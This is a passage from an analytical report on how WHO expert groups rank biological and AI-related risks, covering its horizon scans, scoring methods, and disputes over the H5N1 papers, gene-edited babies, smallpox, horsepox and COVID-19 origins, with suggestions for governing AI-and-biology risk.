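Some of the priorities were technologies, such as peptide bioregulators, molecules that change how cells behave and that someone might aim at the nervous system to subdue a crowd, as Science|Business' *Life scientists have ‘little awareness’* (2022) reported. WHO also warned that funding for COVID-19 research could lead to the discovery of more virulent strains within five years as well as to better countermeasures, according to Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny*. Other priorities were gaps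 in governance, such as the lack of a global framework for dual-use research of concern.

WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022) covered anything, good or bad, that might shape global health over the next two decades. Its 15 topics include vaccine distribution, migrant health, misinformation and phage therapy, which uses viruses to kill bacteria. Seven are mainly matters of policy, and the other eight are technologies or therapies.

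For WHO's *Emerging technologies and scientific innovations* (2023), an expert group scored more than 100 innovations that could help solve health problems. The experts judged each one's potential impact and its chance of wide adoption within five years, in five to ten years, or later. Of the three scans, only the 2021 one produced a list of dangers.

### How 68 proposals became 15 topics

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) argue in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that institutions often collect expert judgement by informal and largely untested methods, although structured methods can give better results. WHO used one such method, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), for both the 2021 and 2022 scans. IDEA is a recent version of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, learn what the rest of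 the group thinks, and then judge again. WHO's experts made estimates both before and after the discussion.

The 2022 scan shows how this works in practice.

1. **Investigate.** WHO invited 33 experts and 29 accepted. The organisers started with people they knew, asked them to suggest others, and found a few more in the literature. All six WHO regions were represented and the numbers of men and women were about equal. The experts proposed 68 topics, after consulting perhaps 270 colleagues, and the organisers merged overlapping ones to get 58.
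2. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gave every topic a score from 1 to 100 for its impact and plausibility, and noted whether they had heard of it before. The organisers kept the top 27.
3. **Discuss.** In February 2021 the experts debated the shortlist in an online forum, which included two two-hour video "summits". Each was asked to research at least two topics that they had not proposed, so that at least three people knew something about every topic.
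4. **Estimate again and aggregate.** The experts rescored the shortlist, and the organisers combined the scores and cut the list by about half again. The group agreed to stop at 15.

Only 16 of the 29 experts took part in the discussion and the second vote. WHO called this number sufficient but small, and would have liked more people from regions such as Africa. Nine of the 16 worked in Europe and none in Africa. None of the 16 listed an AI company or a computer science department as their employer.

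Two AI topics made the final list. The experts expected machine learning for antibiotic discovery to become prominent within five years, and AI systems that support doctors' reasoning to do so in five to ten. WHO ordered the topics by these timeframes and left out the final ranks because it thought ranks would give "an undue sense of certainty and precision", so readers cannot tell whether the AI topics ranked near the top or barely made the list.

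A single score for both impact and plausibility is also hard to interpret. An accident with a 1% chance of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, the same as an event certain to kill 100,000. The scoring sheet has no rule for weighing a small chance against a huge harm, so one expert might give the accident 15 and another 90.

Every topic on the shortlist was one that at least 60% of the experts had heard of. WHO acknowledged "a systematic bias against novel issues" and added that methods of this type frequently miss unlikely events with a high impact. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about biorisk, because an engineered pandemic is such an event.

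WHO has also used a method that scores each criterion separately, to prioritise research on child health. Rudan (2025) describes it in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. Experts propose research ideas, then judge each one against criteria such as whether the research is feasible, whether it would reduce disease and whether it would make health care fairer. They answer yes, no or maybe, or leave a blank if they don't know. Each idea gets a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, so readers can see why it did well. The overall score is the average of these, and funders or the public can give some criteria more weight. Rankings became very stable with 45 to 55 scorers, about three times the 16 who took part in WHO's final vote in 2021. The two tasks differ, so this isn't a strict minimum for a horizon scan, but it suggests that a different 16 people might have produced a rather different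 list.

### Adding up the scores

A group can combine its judgements by talking until the members agree or by using a formula. IDEA uses a formula, and the choice of formula can determine which risk ranks first.

In the following invented example, three experts score three topics out of 1,000.

| Topic | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Mean score | Mean rank | Mean standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
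| X | 900 | 200 | 200 | 433 | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Y | 300 | 250 | 260 | 270 | 1.33 | 0.65 |
| Z | 100 | 100 | 150 | 117 | 3.00 | −1.17 |

X has by far the highest mean score, 433 to Y's 270, but this is entirely due to Expert A, since Experts B and C both put Y first. If the organisers convert each expert's scores to ranks, Y comes first with a mean rank of 1.33, against 1.67 for X (lower is better).

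WHO used standardised scores, or z-scores. The organisers subtract an expert's average score from their score for a topic, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out that expert's scores are. Expert A's scores have an average of 433 and a standard deviation of 340, so A's 900 for X becomes (900 − 433) / 340, or about 1.37. Y also comes first on this measure, but by a smaller margin than on ranks.

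Converting scores adjusts for differences in how experts use the scale. Some are generous and some are harsh, and some spread their marks over the whole scale while others stay within a narrow band. With raw scores, an expert who uses the extremes has more influence than one who doesn't. A's 600-point gap between X and Y is ten times C's 60-point gap, but after standardising it is only about a third larger.

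The conversion can also hide important information. If A is the only one of the three who works on X and has good reason to be alarmed, then the 900 was the most valuable score in the table, and both conversions reduced its influence. No formula can show whether an outlying score comes from knowledge or from temperament, so organisers should publish the spread of the scores and ask the outliers to explain theirs. In the 2021 scan, the scores for the lack of a global dual-use framework appear to have run from 1 to 99. Readers can learn very little about what the group thought from an average of such scores.

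### What discussion can improve or spoil

In the example, A could explain their alarm about X during the discussion. If this persuaded B and C to each give X 100 more points, X would come first on all three measures. The result would be the same if A had no special knowledge and B and C raised their scores because A was the most famous person in the room.

IDEA partly protects against the influence of confident speakers, because experts score anonymously in both rounds and don't have to agree on the scores. WHO's online forum probably also reduced that influence, but made the conversation somewhat shallower.

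Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) took more elaborate precautions in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. Their 38 participants proposed topics in bioengineering and scored 83 of them from 0 to 1,000. The group then discussed the top 41 for about ten minutes each at a workshop in Cambridge. Whoever had proposed a topic had to stay silent until three others had spoken, and at least two "cynics" had researched each topic beforehand. The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates, two to propose more speculative topics and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

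The discussion seems to have mattered a great deal. Eleven of the 20 topics on the final list, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first vote. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. But only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop, and those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among the absentees, so some of the change may reflect who was there. Comparing the same 25 people's scores before and after the discussion would separate the two effects. Even if people did change their minds, this doesn't show that their judgments improved.

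Using devil's advocates seems to be an easy way to counter the bias against unlikely events. The two devil's advocates proposed nine topics, of which six reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20. WHO does not mention using devil's advocates in its 2022 scan, where they might have helped.

IDEA has a fairly good record on questions whose answers can be checked. Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which it did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, it has also helped experts predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. Researchers continue to find new uses for it, and Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) wrote *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* for people who run rare disease trials.

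A horizon scan's rankings are harder to check than predictions. Researchers can test whether a finding replicates and compare forecasts about AI with its measured performance, but no future event will show that migrant health deserved a higher score than telemedicine in 2021. IDEA's success at prediction is therefore only weak evidence that it produces good priorities.

### Ranking pathogens

WHO has better data when it ranks diseases. In 2024 it published *Pathogens prioritization* under its research and development Blueprint, a programme to speed up work on tests, vaccines and treatments for epidemics. More than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens from 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. They considered how each pathogen spreads, how severe the illness is, and whether tests, vaccines and treatments exist.

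These scientists had a big advantage over the horizon scanners. They were all judging pathogens, and they could consult records of past outbreaks and studies of each pathogen. The scanners had to compare phage therapy with vaccine distribution, which have no common unit. The Blueprint also had more than ten times as many experts as the final round of the 2022 scan.

WHO's 2017 and 2018 Blueprint lists named about a dozen priority diseases. The 2024 exercise put more weight on whole families of pathogens. Scientists would study a "prototype" pathogen in each family and use what they learn to respond faster if a relative starts to spread. This makes sense when nobody knows which virus will cause the next pandemic. Kemp and colleagues noted in 2020 that many COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms developed for other diseases, such as influenza and Ebola.

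The drawback is that a list of families excludes much less. Advice to study every family doesn't help much when a funder has money for only three vaccines and must choose which ones to support.

The same approach would suit AI. Experts could list worrying abilities, such as guiding a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, rather than specific models, because a list of models would be out of date within months. They could then rate each ability by how much harm it might enable and what defences exist, much as the Blueprint's scientists looked at virulence and vaccines. They would have less data than those scientists had, although uplift studies could supply some.

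### AI as a tool for clinics

In *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), Jason Tucker of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm examined how WHO portrays AI in all eight foresight documents that its research department published between 2021 and 2024, including the three scans. He sorted the passages on AI into "weak" and "strong" narratives. A weak narrative concerns a specific use in a specific setting, such as reading medical images for tuberculosis. A strong one presents AI as human-like, superintelligent, a threat to human existence, or a powerful force that policymakers must tame.

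Tucker counted 34 weak passages and only three strong ones, two of which had identical wording. All three strong passages were in introductory material, where they helped justify the exercise. None of the documents mentioned the possibility of superintelligence or general-purpose AI. The 2021 dual-use scan had one weak passage, the 2022 scan had two, and the 2023 scan had 19, on subjects such as diagnosis and predicting protein shapes.

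In the 2023 exercise, 79% of participants rated AI and machine learning as highly or very highly relevant. This put AI below big data (88%) and cloud computing (84%), and level with building and maintaining broad health infrastructure.

The best defence of WHO is that its member states have to make decisions about specific uses. WHO told them in 2022 that AI systems for supporting doctors' decisions had so far had a small to moderate effect on care, and that they might work poorly where data are bad. A health minister can act on this, for example by delaying a purchase, but a warning that AI may transform civilisation doesn't help the minister decide what to buy, ban or inspect. Companies also have a commercial interest in grand claims about AI and medicine, so a sober list of narrow uses may save poor countries money. Tucker himself sees the emphasis on such uses partly as resistance to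 the idea that AI can solve every problem in health care. WHO described the 2022 scan as a way to set priorities on matters relevant to WHO, not to predict events or find highly novel developments.

This is a good defence of the 2022 and 2023 scans. It works less well for the 2021 scan, because misuse was the whole subject and AI still hardly appeared. Tucker's two categories also obscure the danger that matters most for AIxBio. Using an AI model to design toxins, or a chatbot to help a novice grow a virus, is a narrow use, but either might contribute to a catastrophe. WHO could have kept its practical focus on specific uses and still included these.

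### The lists in late 2026

Several of the 2022 choices look sound today. Pandemic preparedness, misinformation and AI support for doctors all remain important, and the AI support arrived at least as fast as the experts expected. WHO issued guidance on large multimodal models in health care in January 2024, less than three years after the experts' final vote.

The largest omission was the general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after the vote. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. By August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* had listed AI design tools among the advances that lower technical barriers faster than regulators can adapt.

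The experts also treated AI and phage therapy as separate topics. In September 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that it had used an AI model trained on genomes to design complete phages, some of which killed bacteria in the laboratory. This was good news for medicine, but it also showed that AI could design a working virus, though one that infects only bacteria. Tucker found that WHO largely discussed AI separately from other technologies in its foresight documents, and in this case doing so obscured a development with both benefits and risks.

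People in early 2021 can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict ChatGPT, but they could have noticed the risk from biological design tools, which Kemp and colleagues had identified in 2020. Their list included protein design, which they expected machine learning to make much easier, and they warned that someone could use it to make agents more lethal or more specific. They placed this issue within the next five years.

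### Who decides what counts as a priority?

Kemp led the 2020 bioengineering scan and helped organise WHO's 2022 scan as a consultant. At least three other people took part in both, and the procedures were almost the same, but one group warned about AI-designed proteins and the other chose AI for finding antibiotics. Part of this difference must come from the other participants, who were not the same, but the questions also differed. Kemp asked for important new issues in bioengineering, while WHO asked what would shape the future of global health. People answering WHO's question during a pandemic naturally thought about vaccines, and their scores agreed most closely on topics related to the pandemic.

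Whoever writes the question put to the experts probably has the most influence over which risks they list. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has run horizon scans solely on AIxBio (the overlap between AI and biology), so the subject doesn't have to compete with others, such as telemedicine, for a place on the list.

Tucker points out that WHO chose the experts, the method and the framing, and he argues that the experts' participation helped to legitimise priorities that WHO already had. He coded the passages alone, and he could study only the published documents, which show what WHO emphasised but not why. Some experts may have proposed a much more alarming item on AI that the others voted down. WHO could settle this by publishing its long lists, including the 43 topics from 2022 that did not appear separately in the final 15.

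The 2021 scan gives Tucker's argument some support. One of its priorities was the lack of a global framework for dual-use research. According to the scan's introduction, WHO was already developing such a framework, which it issued the following year. The experts had endorsed a project already under way, so the framework's release doesn't show that their ranking changed policy.

The scan had a modest influence on WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). The framework states that the 15 priorities "merit close attention" and cites the scan on cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers and could give more people access to biotechnology.

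The 2022 scan has the same timing problem. Its list included pandemic preparedness, and WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. But they had agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, before WHO published the scan.

Spending is even harder to influence, because a list of priorities comes with no funding and donors with other interests can ignore it. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, paid for both the 2022 scan to identify priorities and some of the follow-up on biorisk, the Ugandan pilot of the framework.

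The child health exercises provide rare evidence of what funders think of experts' rankings. In 2009 WHO invited 40 representatives of funding organisations to Geneva and showed them the top ten research priorities for each of five major causes of child death. Sixteen agreed to rank each list anonymously and divide an imaginary $100 among its ten priorities. The average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, compared with $10 under an even split. Rudan reported that the funders' preferences often differed from the researchers' and concluded that such exercises should involve funders from an early stage.

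Rudan also writes that the five WHO exercises directed global funding towards the main causes of child death. He led the development of the method and coordinated those exercises, so he knows them well but is hardly neutral. Testing the claim would require comparing spending on the chosen topics with spending on similar topics that narrowly missed the list, before and after publication.

Kemp and colleagues give a more promising example from Antarctic science, where they report that horizon scans directed funding and policy and helped form the basis for research roadmaps. Antarctic science is probably an easy case because it is a small field with a few large public funders. Biorisk has many more funders, and AI companies pay for much of the relevant work on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 in *Building capacity in technology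 horizon scanning* and still listed interpreting early signals among the challenges. It called for robust standards and international collaboration so that scans would inform policy.

A ranking is more likely to have an effect if the people who must act on it help produce it. IARC, for instance, uses priority lists to choose subjects for its own evaluations. WHO took a similar approach to disease surveillance in *Research prioritization for pandemic and epidemic intelligence*, setting research priorities with GloPID-R, a network of research funders.

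WHO could do the same for AIxBio. It promised to review its dual-use framework three to five years after publication, so the review is due by September 2027. A new scan focused on AI and biological misuse, with funders and people who test AI models among the scorers, could inform that review.

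## What did expert groups achieve in real disputes over risky biology?

The influence of WHO's priority lists on later decisions is hard to trace, partly because nobody was waiting for the lists. Disputes test expert groups more clearly, because editors, governments or laboratories need an answer and outsiders can often see whether they follow it. Since 2011, expert groups have advised on whether journals should publish two bird flu studies, how governments should oversee human genome editing, and how the COVID-19 pandemic began. A WHO committee has also reviewed research on the smallpox virus since 1999.

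### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 the editors of *Science* and *Nature* each had a manuscript that some people thought too dangerous to publish. Teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. The experiments suggested that it could become able to spread more easily between people.

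The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should do. The board unanimously advised publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In a January 2012 article, included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members judged the potential harm of full publication to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits.

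This advice was not binding, but the journals and the researchers reluctantly accepted it, on condition that somebody set up a way for health authorities and other flu scientists to get the missing details, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. A group of 39 leading flu scientists also announced, on 20 January 2012, a 60-day pause in research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

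WHO then invited 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, and heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka. WHO told them to find practical solutions, not to debate the wider merits of such research. They agreed that the pause should continue and that the two laboratories should keep their viruses where they were. They also preferred to see the papers published in full, but only after a review of safety and security and an effort to explain the work to the public, and they set no dates for any of this.

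The group rejected partial publication as unworkable. Nobody had decided who would be entitled to the missing details, who would check the applicants, or how hundreds of scientists in different countries would keep a secret. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts anyway, because the methods were not new.

Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the meeting, told reporters that two participants did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They were Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work. WHO's list of "consensus points" records the preference for full disclosure but not their dissent.

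The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 for communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, *Science* published Fouchier's in June, and the scientists ended their pause the following January.

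### How much did membership matter?

The Geneva participant list, reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO releases list of participants* (2012), leaned heavily towards flu science. Seven of the 22 worked in WHO's own network of influenza reference laboratories. Three were Fouchier, Kawaoka and a colleague of Fouchier's at Erasmus, and two were editors at the journals that wanted to publish the papers. Most of the others were health officials or scientists at national institutes. One was a specialist in ethics and law, and only Keim represented a biosecurity body.

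Fukuda later explained that WHO had mostly chosen people who were involved in the research, had supplied the original viruses, or might help carry out a solution. This was sensible for a practical meeting, but it meant that many participants had something to lose from restrictions. Keim called the participants an important group but "only part of the global community that needs to be engaged", in CIDRAP's *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012).

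WHO had its own interest in protecting a framework that its member states had adopted in May 2011 after years of difficult negotiation. Under the framework, countries share flu viruses and receive benefits such as vaccines in return. A country that sent samples but could not read the resulting research would have had a reason to stop sending them. In December 2011, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the agreement and the heavy involvement of scientists would bias the meeting against restrictions.

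The American board had a slant too. The government had created it after the 2001 anthrax attacks to think about misuse. All 22 members who signed the January article worked in the United States, including one at a national biodefence institute. H5N1 was infecting people in Indonesia and Viet Nam, and both countries had scientists at the Geneva meeting, but neither had a member on the board.

So membership probably explains much of why the board in Washington was unanimous and the group in Geneva split 20 to 2 the other way. It can't explain why the board changed its mind, because few if any of its members had changed between the autumn and March.

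Some of the change came from better information. Fouchier and Kawaoka had presented unpublished data in Geneva and then revised their papers. The board also received new findings about how the virus was evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. Most members now thought the papers were of less immediate use to an attacker, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data made his viruses look as dangerous as the natural strain they came from, and they doubted that flu surveillance was good enough to use the findings.

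The practical problem raised in Geneva also mattered. US export control law would have made it impossible to share the withheld details with foreign scientists. CTV News reported that one board member said afterwards that the board would have preferred partial publication but had concluded it wasn't feasible. Someone could therefore have agreed both with the board in December that withholding the details was best and with the Geneva group in February that it couldn't be done.

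One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, blamed the agenda. (He directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.) In a leaked letter to the NIH official responsible for the board, he called the information presented in March "one-sided". He wrote that members heard how useful the data would be for spotting dangerous strains but were not briefed on whether existing surveillance could spot them in time. David Relman, another dissenter, considered these complaints legitimate. Osterholm was a flu expert, so expertise in flu did not guarantee support for full publication. His complaint also suggests that staff can influence a panel's answer through the agenda, without changing its members.

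A differently chosen WHO group would probably have disagreed more and might have said more about security, but it would still have had no system for sharing the withheld details. The meeting did get the researchers to explain their data to their critics, and the US government reconvened its board in light of that. The law professor David Fidler therefore undersold the meeting a little in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, where he judged that it left the dispute roughly where it had been, with both sides holding their positions and everything on pause.

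Both panels also came too late to do the most good, because the viruses already existed. The American board said that institutions should address such concerns early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. On 29 March 2012 the US government introduced regular reviews of federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress had stricter options, such as licensing researchers or requiring federal review before publication, but the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* warned that these might reduce the number and quality of studies.

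### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. WHO set up an expert committee the following month to examine the scientific, ethical, social and legal questions, according to WHO's *Human genome editing*. Its remit covered both somatic editing, which changes cells in one patient, for example to treat a blood disease, and heritable editing, which makes changes to an embryo that the future child can pass on.

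Edwin Cameron, a South African constitutional court judge, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US drug regulator, led the committee. This choice of leaders was broader than the guest list for the bird flu meeting, and it suited the committee's task. Nobody seriously disputed that He's experiment had been reckless, so the committee had to work out which rules already existed, where they had gaps, and what a country with no rules should do first.

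The committee gave its most urgent advice early. In March 2019 it said it would be irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with clinical uses of heritable editing. That July, Tedros asked regulators in every country not to allow such work until they had properly considered its implications. WHO opened the first version of a registry of genome editing trials in August 2019.

The committee's full advice came out on 12 July 2021 as a governance framework and a separate set of recommendations. The committee wanted a global registry covering all forms of genetic manipulation and a way for whistle-blowers to report unethical or unsafe research, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021). Several foreign scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans before he announced the births but had no obvious place to report them. But WHO can't investigate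 a clinic, so it would have to pass any report to the national authorities, whom the whistle-blower might not trust.

The committee wanted researchers to make all studies public but acknowledged the registry's main weakness, that it wouldn't necessarily stop unprincipled scientists. He Jiankui had entered his own trial in China's clinical trial registry, but only in November 2018, long after he had begun and shortly before the announcement. A registry is still useful for honest researchers, and it gives journals and funders a simple rule to enforce, which is to refuse to publish or pay for unregistered trials.

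It is hard to show that any country acted because of WHO's 2021 advice. China responded most strongly to the scandal, but a Chinese court had sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and a law making it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos took effect in March 2021, four months before WHO published its framework. In 2024 China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable editing. These fit WHO's advice, but the government had many reasons of its own to prevent a repeat. Many other countries had banned heritable editing well before 2018.

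*WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*, a commentary from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, considered the reports significant because they showed WHO's readiness to lead and its apparent commitment to long-term work on the subject. That may be fair, and a health ministry writing its first law on genome editing now has something to copy. Finding out whether ministries do copy it would require a survey of national laws before and after 2021. The early statement may have mattered more than the framework, since it came while regulators were still deciding how to react, but no one can tell how many doctors would have tried to repeat He's experiment without it.

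### Smallpox

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk, may now keep variola, the virus that causes the disease. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date in 1999 for destroying these stocks, then postponed it so that scientists could finish work on tests, drugs and vaccines. WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research has overseen that work since 1999.

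The committee has more influence over individual experiments than most WHO groups do. A scientist at either laboratory who wants to experiment with the live virus must first send a proposal to its scientific subcommittee. The committee assesses the research, WHO inspects the two sites for safety and security, and separate rules govern who else may receive the virus's DNA. The committee's reports go to the Assembly every year, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

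In 2004 the committee had to decide whether scientists could genetically engineer variola for the first time. American and Russian researchers wanted to add a marker gene that glows green, which would help them screen possible drugs faster. The committee's chairman, Geoffrey Smith of Imperial College London, told Walgate in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the members had voted in favour. According to WHO, all the live-virus proposals that the committee's subcommittee approved for 2013–14 extended existing projects.

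The committee has also advised, by consensus, that the two laboratories should keep the virus so that the research can continue. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review it by 2029. The committee has an awkward incentive to favor keeping the virus, since its job would largely disappear if the virus were destroyed. The people who know enough about poxviruses to judge the research also tend to value it. The Assembly provides some protection because its member states make the final decision on destruction.

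The arrangement depends on the cooperation of both host countries. One of the two stocks is in Atlanta, and the United States says it has left WHO. American officials could keep submitting proposals and admitting inspectors, since they have good reasons to want to know what happens at VECTOR, but it would now be easier for them to stop.

### Horsepox

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made live horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, and the team hoped to use it to develop a better smallpox vaccine. But horsepox is closely related to the smallpox virus, and many biosecurity experts thought the work made it easier to recreate smallpox.

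Evans told WHO's smallpox committee about the work at its November 2016 meeting, after he had finished it. He had not needed the committee's approval, because its authority covers variola but not related viruses. The members could only discuss the implications and report them to WHO. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after two other journals had rejected it.

In June 2015, a year before Evans's team made horsepox, an independent group convened by WHO concluded that cheap and widely available DNA synthesis had increased the risk of smallpox returning. The group urged WHO to revise its rules on making and using variola DNA. Those rules already barred every institution except the two repositories from holding more than a fifth of the variola genome, but only national law can make them binding on a private company or a university. The group had identified the risk correctly, but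 its warning changed very little about what a laboratory in Canada could do.

The committee has since had to weigh the benefits as well. According to WHO's summary of the committee's November 2021 meeting, members noted that one country had reconstructed the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before the first case was reported there. This gave scientists an early start on tests and vaccines. A total ban on building viruses from sequences would have prevented that too, so the committee would have faced a hard decision even if it had been in charge.

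### The origins of COVID-19

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked WHO to help find the source of the COVID-19 virus. A joint mission of international and Chinese experts investigated in China in early 2021 but did not find the source. WHO then created the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO, or the "origins group") to design a general method for investigating new diseases and to apply it to COVID-19. WHO published the method in 2024.

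WHO first proposed 26 members, but reopened applications for three days in late 2021 to attract more people from biosafety, ethics and the social sciences, the South China Morning Post reported. The final group had 27 members, mostly virologists, epidemiologists and specialists in animal health. Its members included a Canadian biosafety inspector and Yungui Yang, deputy director of the Beijing Institute of Genomics.

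The group held 52 meetings before it published its conclusions on 27 June 2025, in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). It considered four explanations:

- **Spread from animals**, either directly from bats or through another species. The group found this the best supported by the available evidence.
- **An accident during research**, in a laboratory or while collecting samples in the field. The group could neither confirm this nor rule it out.
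- **Imported frozen food**, which the Chinese government favours. The group had seen no new evidence for it since 2022.
- **Deliberate engineering followed by a leak.** The group found no scientific evidence that favoured this over natural evolution.

The strongest evidence for an animal source came from swabs taken at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. Independent researchers found the virus in the same stalls as DNA from wild animals that can catch it. This shows that susceptible animals were at the market before it closed on 1 January 2020, but not that any were infected. The closest known bat viruses are about 96 to 97% identical to the human virus, which is too distant for any to be its direct source. The group also noted that no positives had been reported among 43,850 samples from Wuhan's blood bank from before December 2019, so the virus had probably not been spreading widely there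 before then.

The members had no original raw data from any source. They knew of more than 500 genetic sequences from early patients that China had not shared. They also lacked the health and safety records of Wuhan's laboratories and details about the animals on sale in the city and their origins. WHO asked the Chinese government for audits and interviews with laboratory staff, but the government refused and suggested investigating laboratories in other countries instead.

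Governments other than China also held back information. WHO asked for the material behind several American government reports and did not get it. Germany replied that it was still preparing its own report. The group could therefore read the conclusions of intelligence agencies but not check them. The American agencies also disagreed. In 2021 four of them favoured an animal source with low confidence, and one favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence.

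Not all members endorsed the report. Yang and two colleagues from institutes in Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors. Carlos Morel did the same and resigned on 13 June 2025, two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman, from Cuba, remained an author, but a footnote records that she disagreed with evaluating the laboratory explanation at all. WHO did not publish the four members' reasons for withdrawing their names. Some may have objected to the science and others may have felt pressure at home, even though all served in a personal capacity.

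Announcing the report, Tedros said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", according to WHO (2025). His summary was looser than the group's own, which found little to support two of the four hypotheses. In a February 2026 *Nature* article, 23 of the original members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source, according to an excerpt in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*.

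Inter Press Service (2025) described wide criticism that the group had produced nothing new, and quoted one critic who thought it added "almost nothing" to the work of a few independent investigators. The critics were right that the group found no new evidence, but it had no power to collect any. It did carefully list which records are missing and which studies scientists could still do, such as testing stored samples from 2019. A government that wanted to settle the question could start from that list.

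WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026), published on 27 April, lists 24 people proposed for the group's second term, which runs until 2028. Their appointment was subject to two weeks of public comment. Eight had served in the first term, including the chair, Marietjie Venter, and the vice-chair, Jean-Claude Manuguerra. Maxwell Otim Onapa, the Ugandan member of WHO's dual-use group, was also listed. Nobody on the list worked in mainland China or Russia. That may make the next report easier to agree on, but it could also give Beijing another reason to dismiss the findings. However, the group did not get the Wuhan records even with Yang as a member.

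### Who held what the experts needed

The smallpox committee could stop an experiment in Atlanta because two known laboratories held all the legal stocks of variola, and their governments had agreed to submit research on it for review. The committee could only listen to Evans, because any well-equipped laboratory could work on horsepox. Its members were no less competent when they discussed horsepox, so better experts or better arguments don't explain these outcomes very well.

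The bird flu dispute fits this pattern, although the control was informal and temporary. The two teams with the data and the two journals with the manuscripts all chose to wait while the experts deliberated. Otherwise, neither panel would have had much to decide. In genome editing, thousands of laboratories and clinics have the necessary tools, and no one could get them all to wait. A few institutions in Wuhan have the most important records on the origins of COVID-19, but their government never agreed to hand them over.

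Lack of data was clearly the immediate obstacle for the origins group, but access to data may not be a rival explanation for what the groups achieved. More data might not have produced agreement, since the American intelligence agencies had secret information and still disagreed, as did the American biosecurity board after its classified briefing. Access to data also tends to come with control. The smallpox committee knows what is happening at the two repositories because scientists there have to tell it before they start work.

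All of this depends on states being willing to cooperate, since the smallpox system would collapse if the United States or Russia withdrew. But states are more willing when few parties have to agree and none of them gives up much. Variola is an easy case in both respects, because the disease has been eradicated and hardly anyone makes money from the virus. Four famous disputes are also a small sample, and less publicized ones might show a different pattern.

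For the chatbot question, this pattern suggests that before choosing any experts, WHO should find out who can withhold or change a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can delay a release, add safeguards or let outsiders test it, much as the journals held back the bird flu papers. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no one can recall every copy, and a panel's advice would come too late, as the smallpox committee's did with horsepox. WHO might therefore achieve more by getting a handful of developers to agree to wait for advice before a release than by writing another framework, though it would have to advise them much faster than the origins group did.

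## What do forums outside WHO add on AI and biology?

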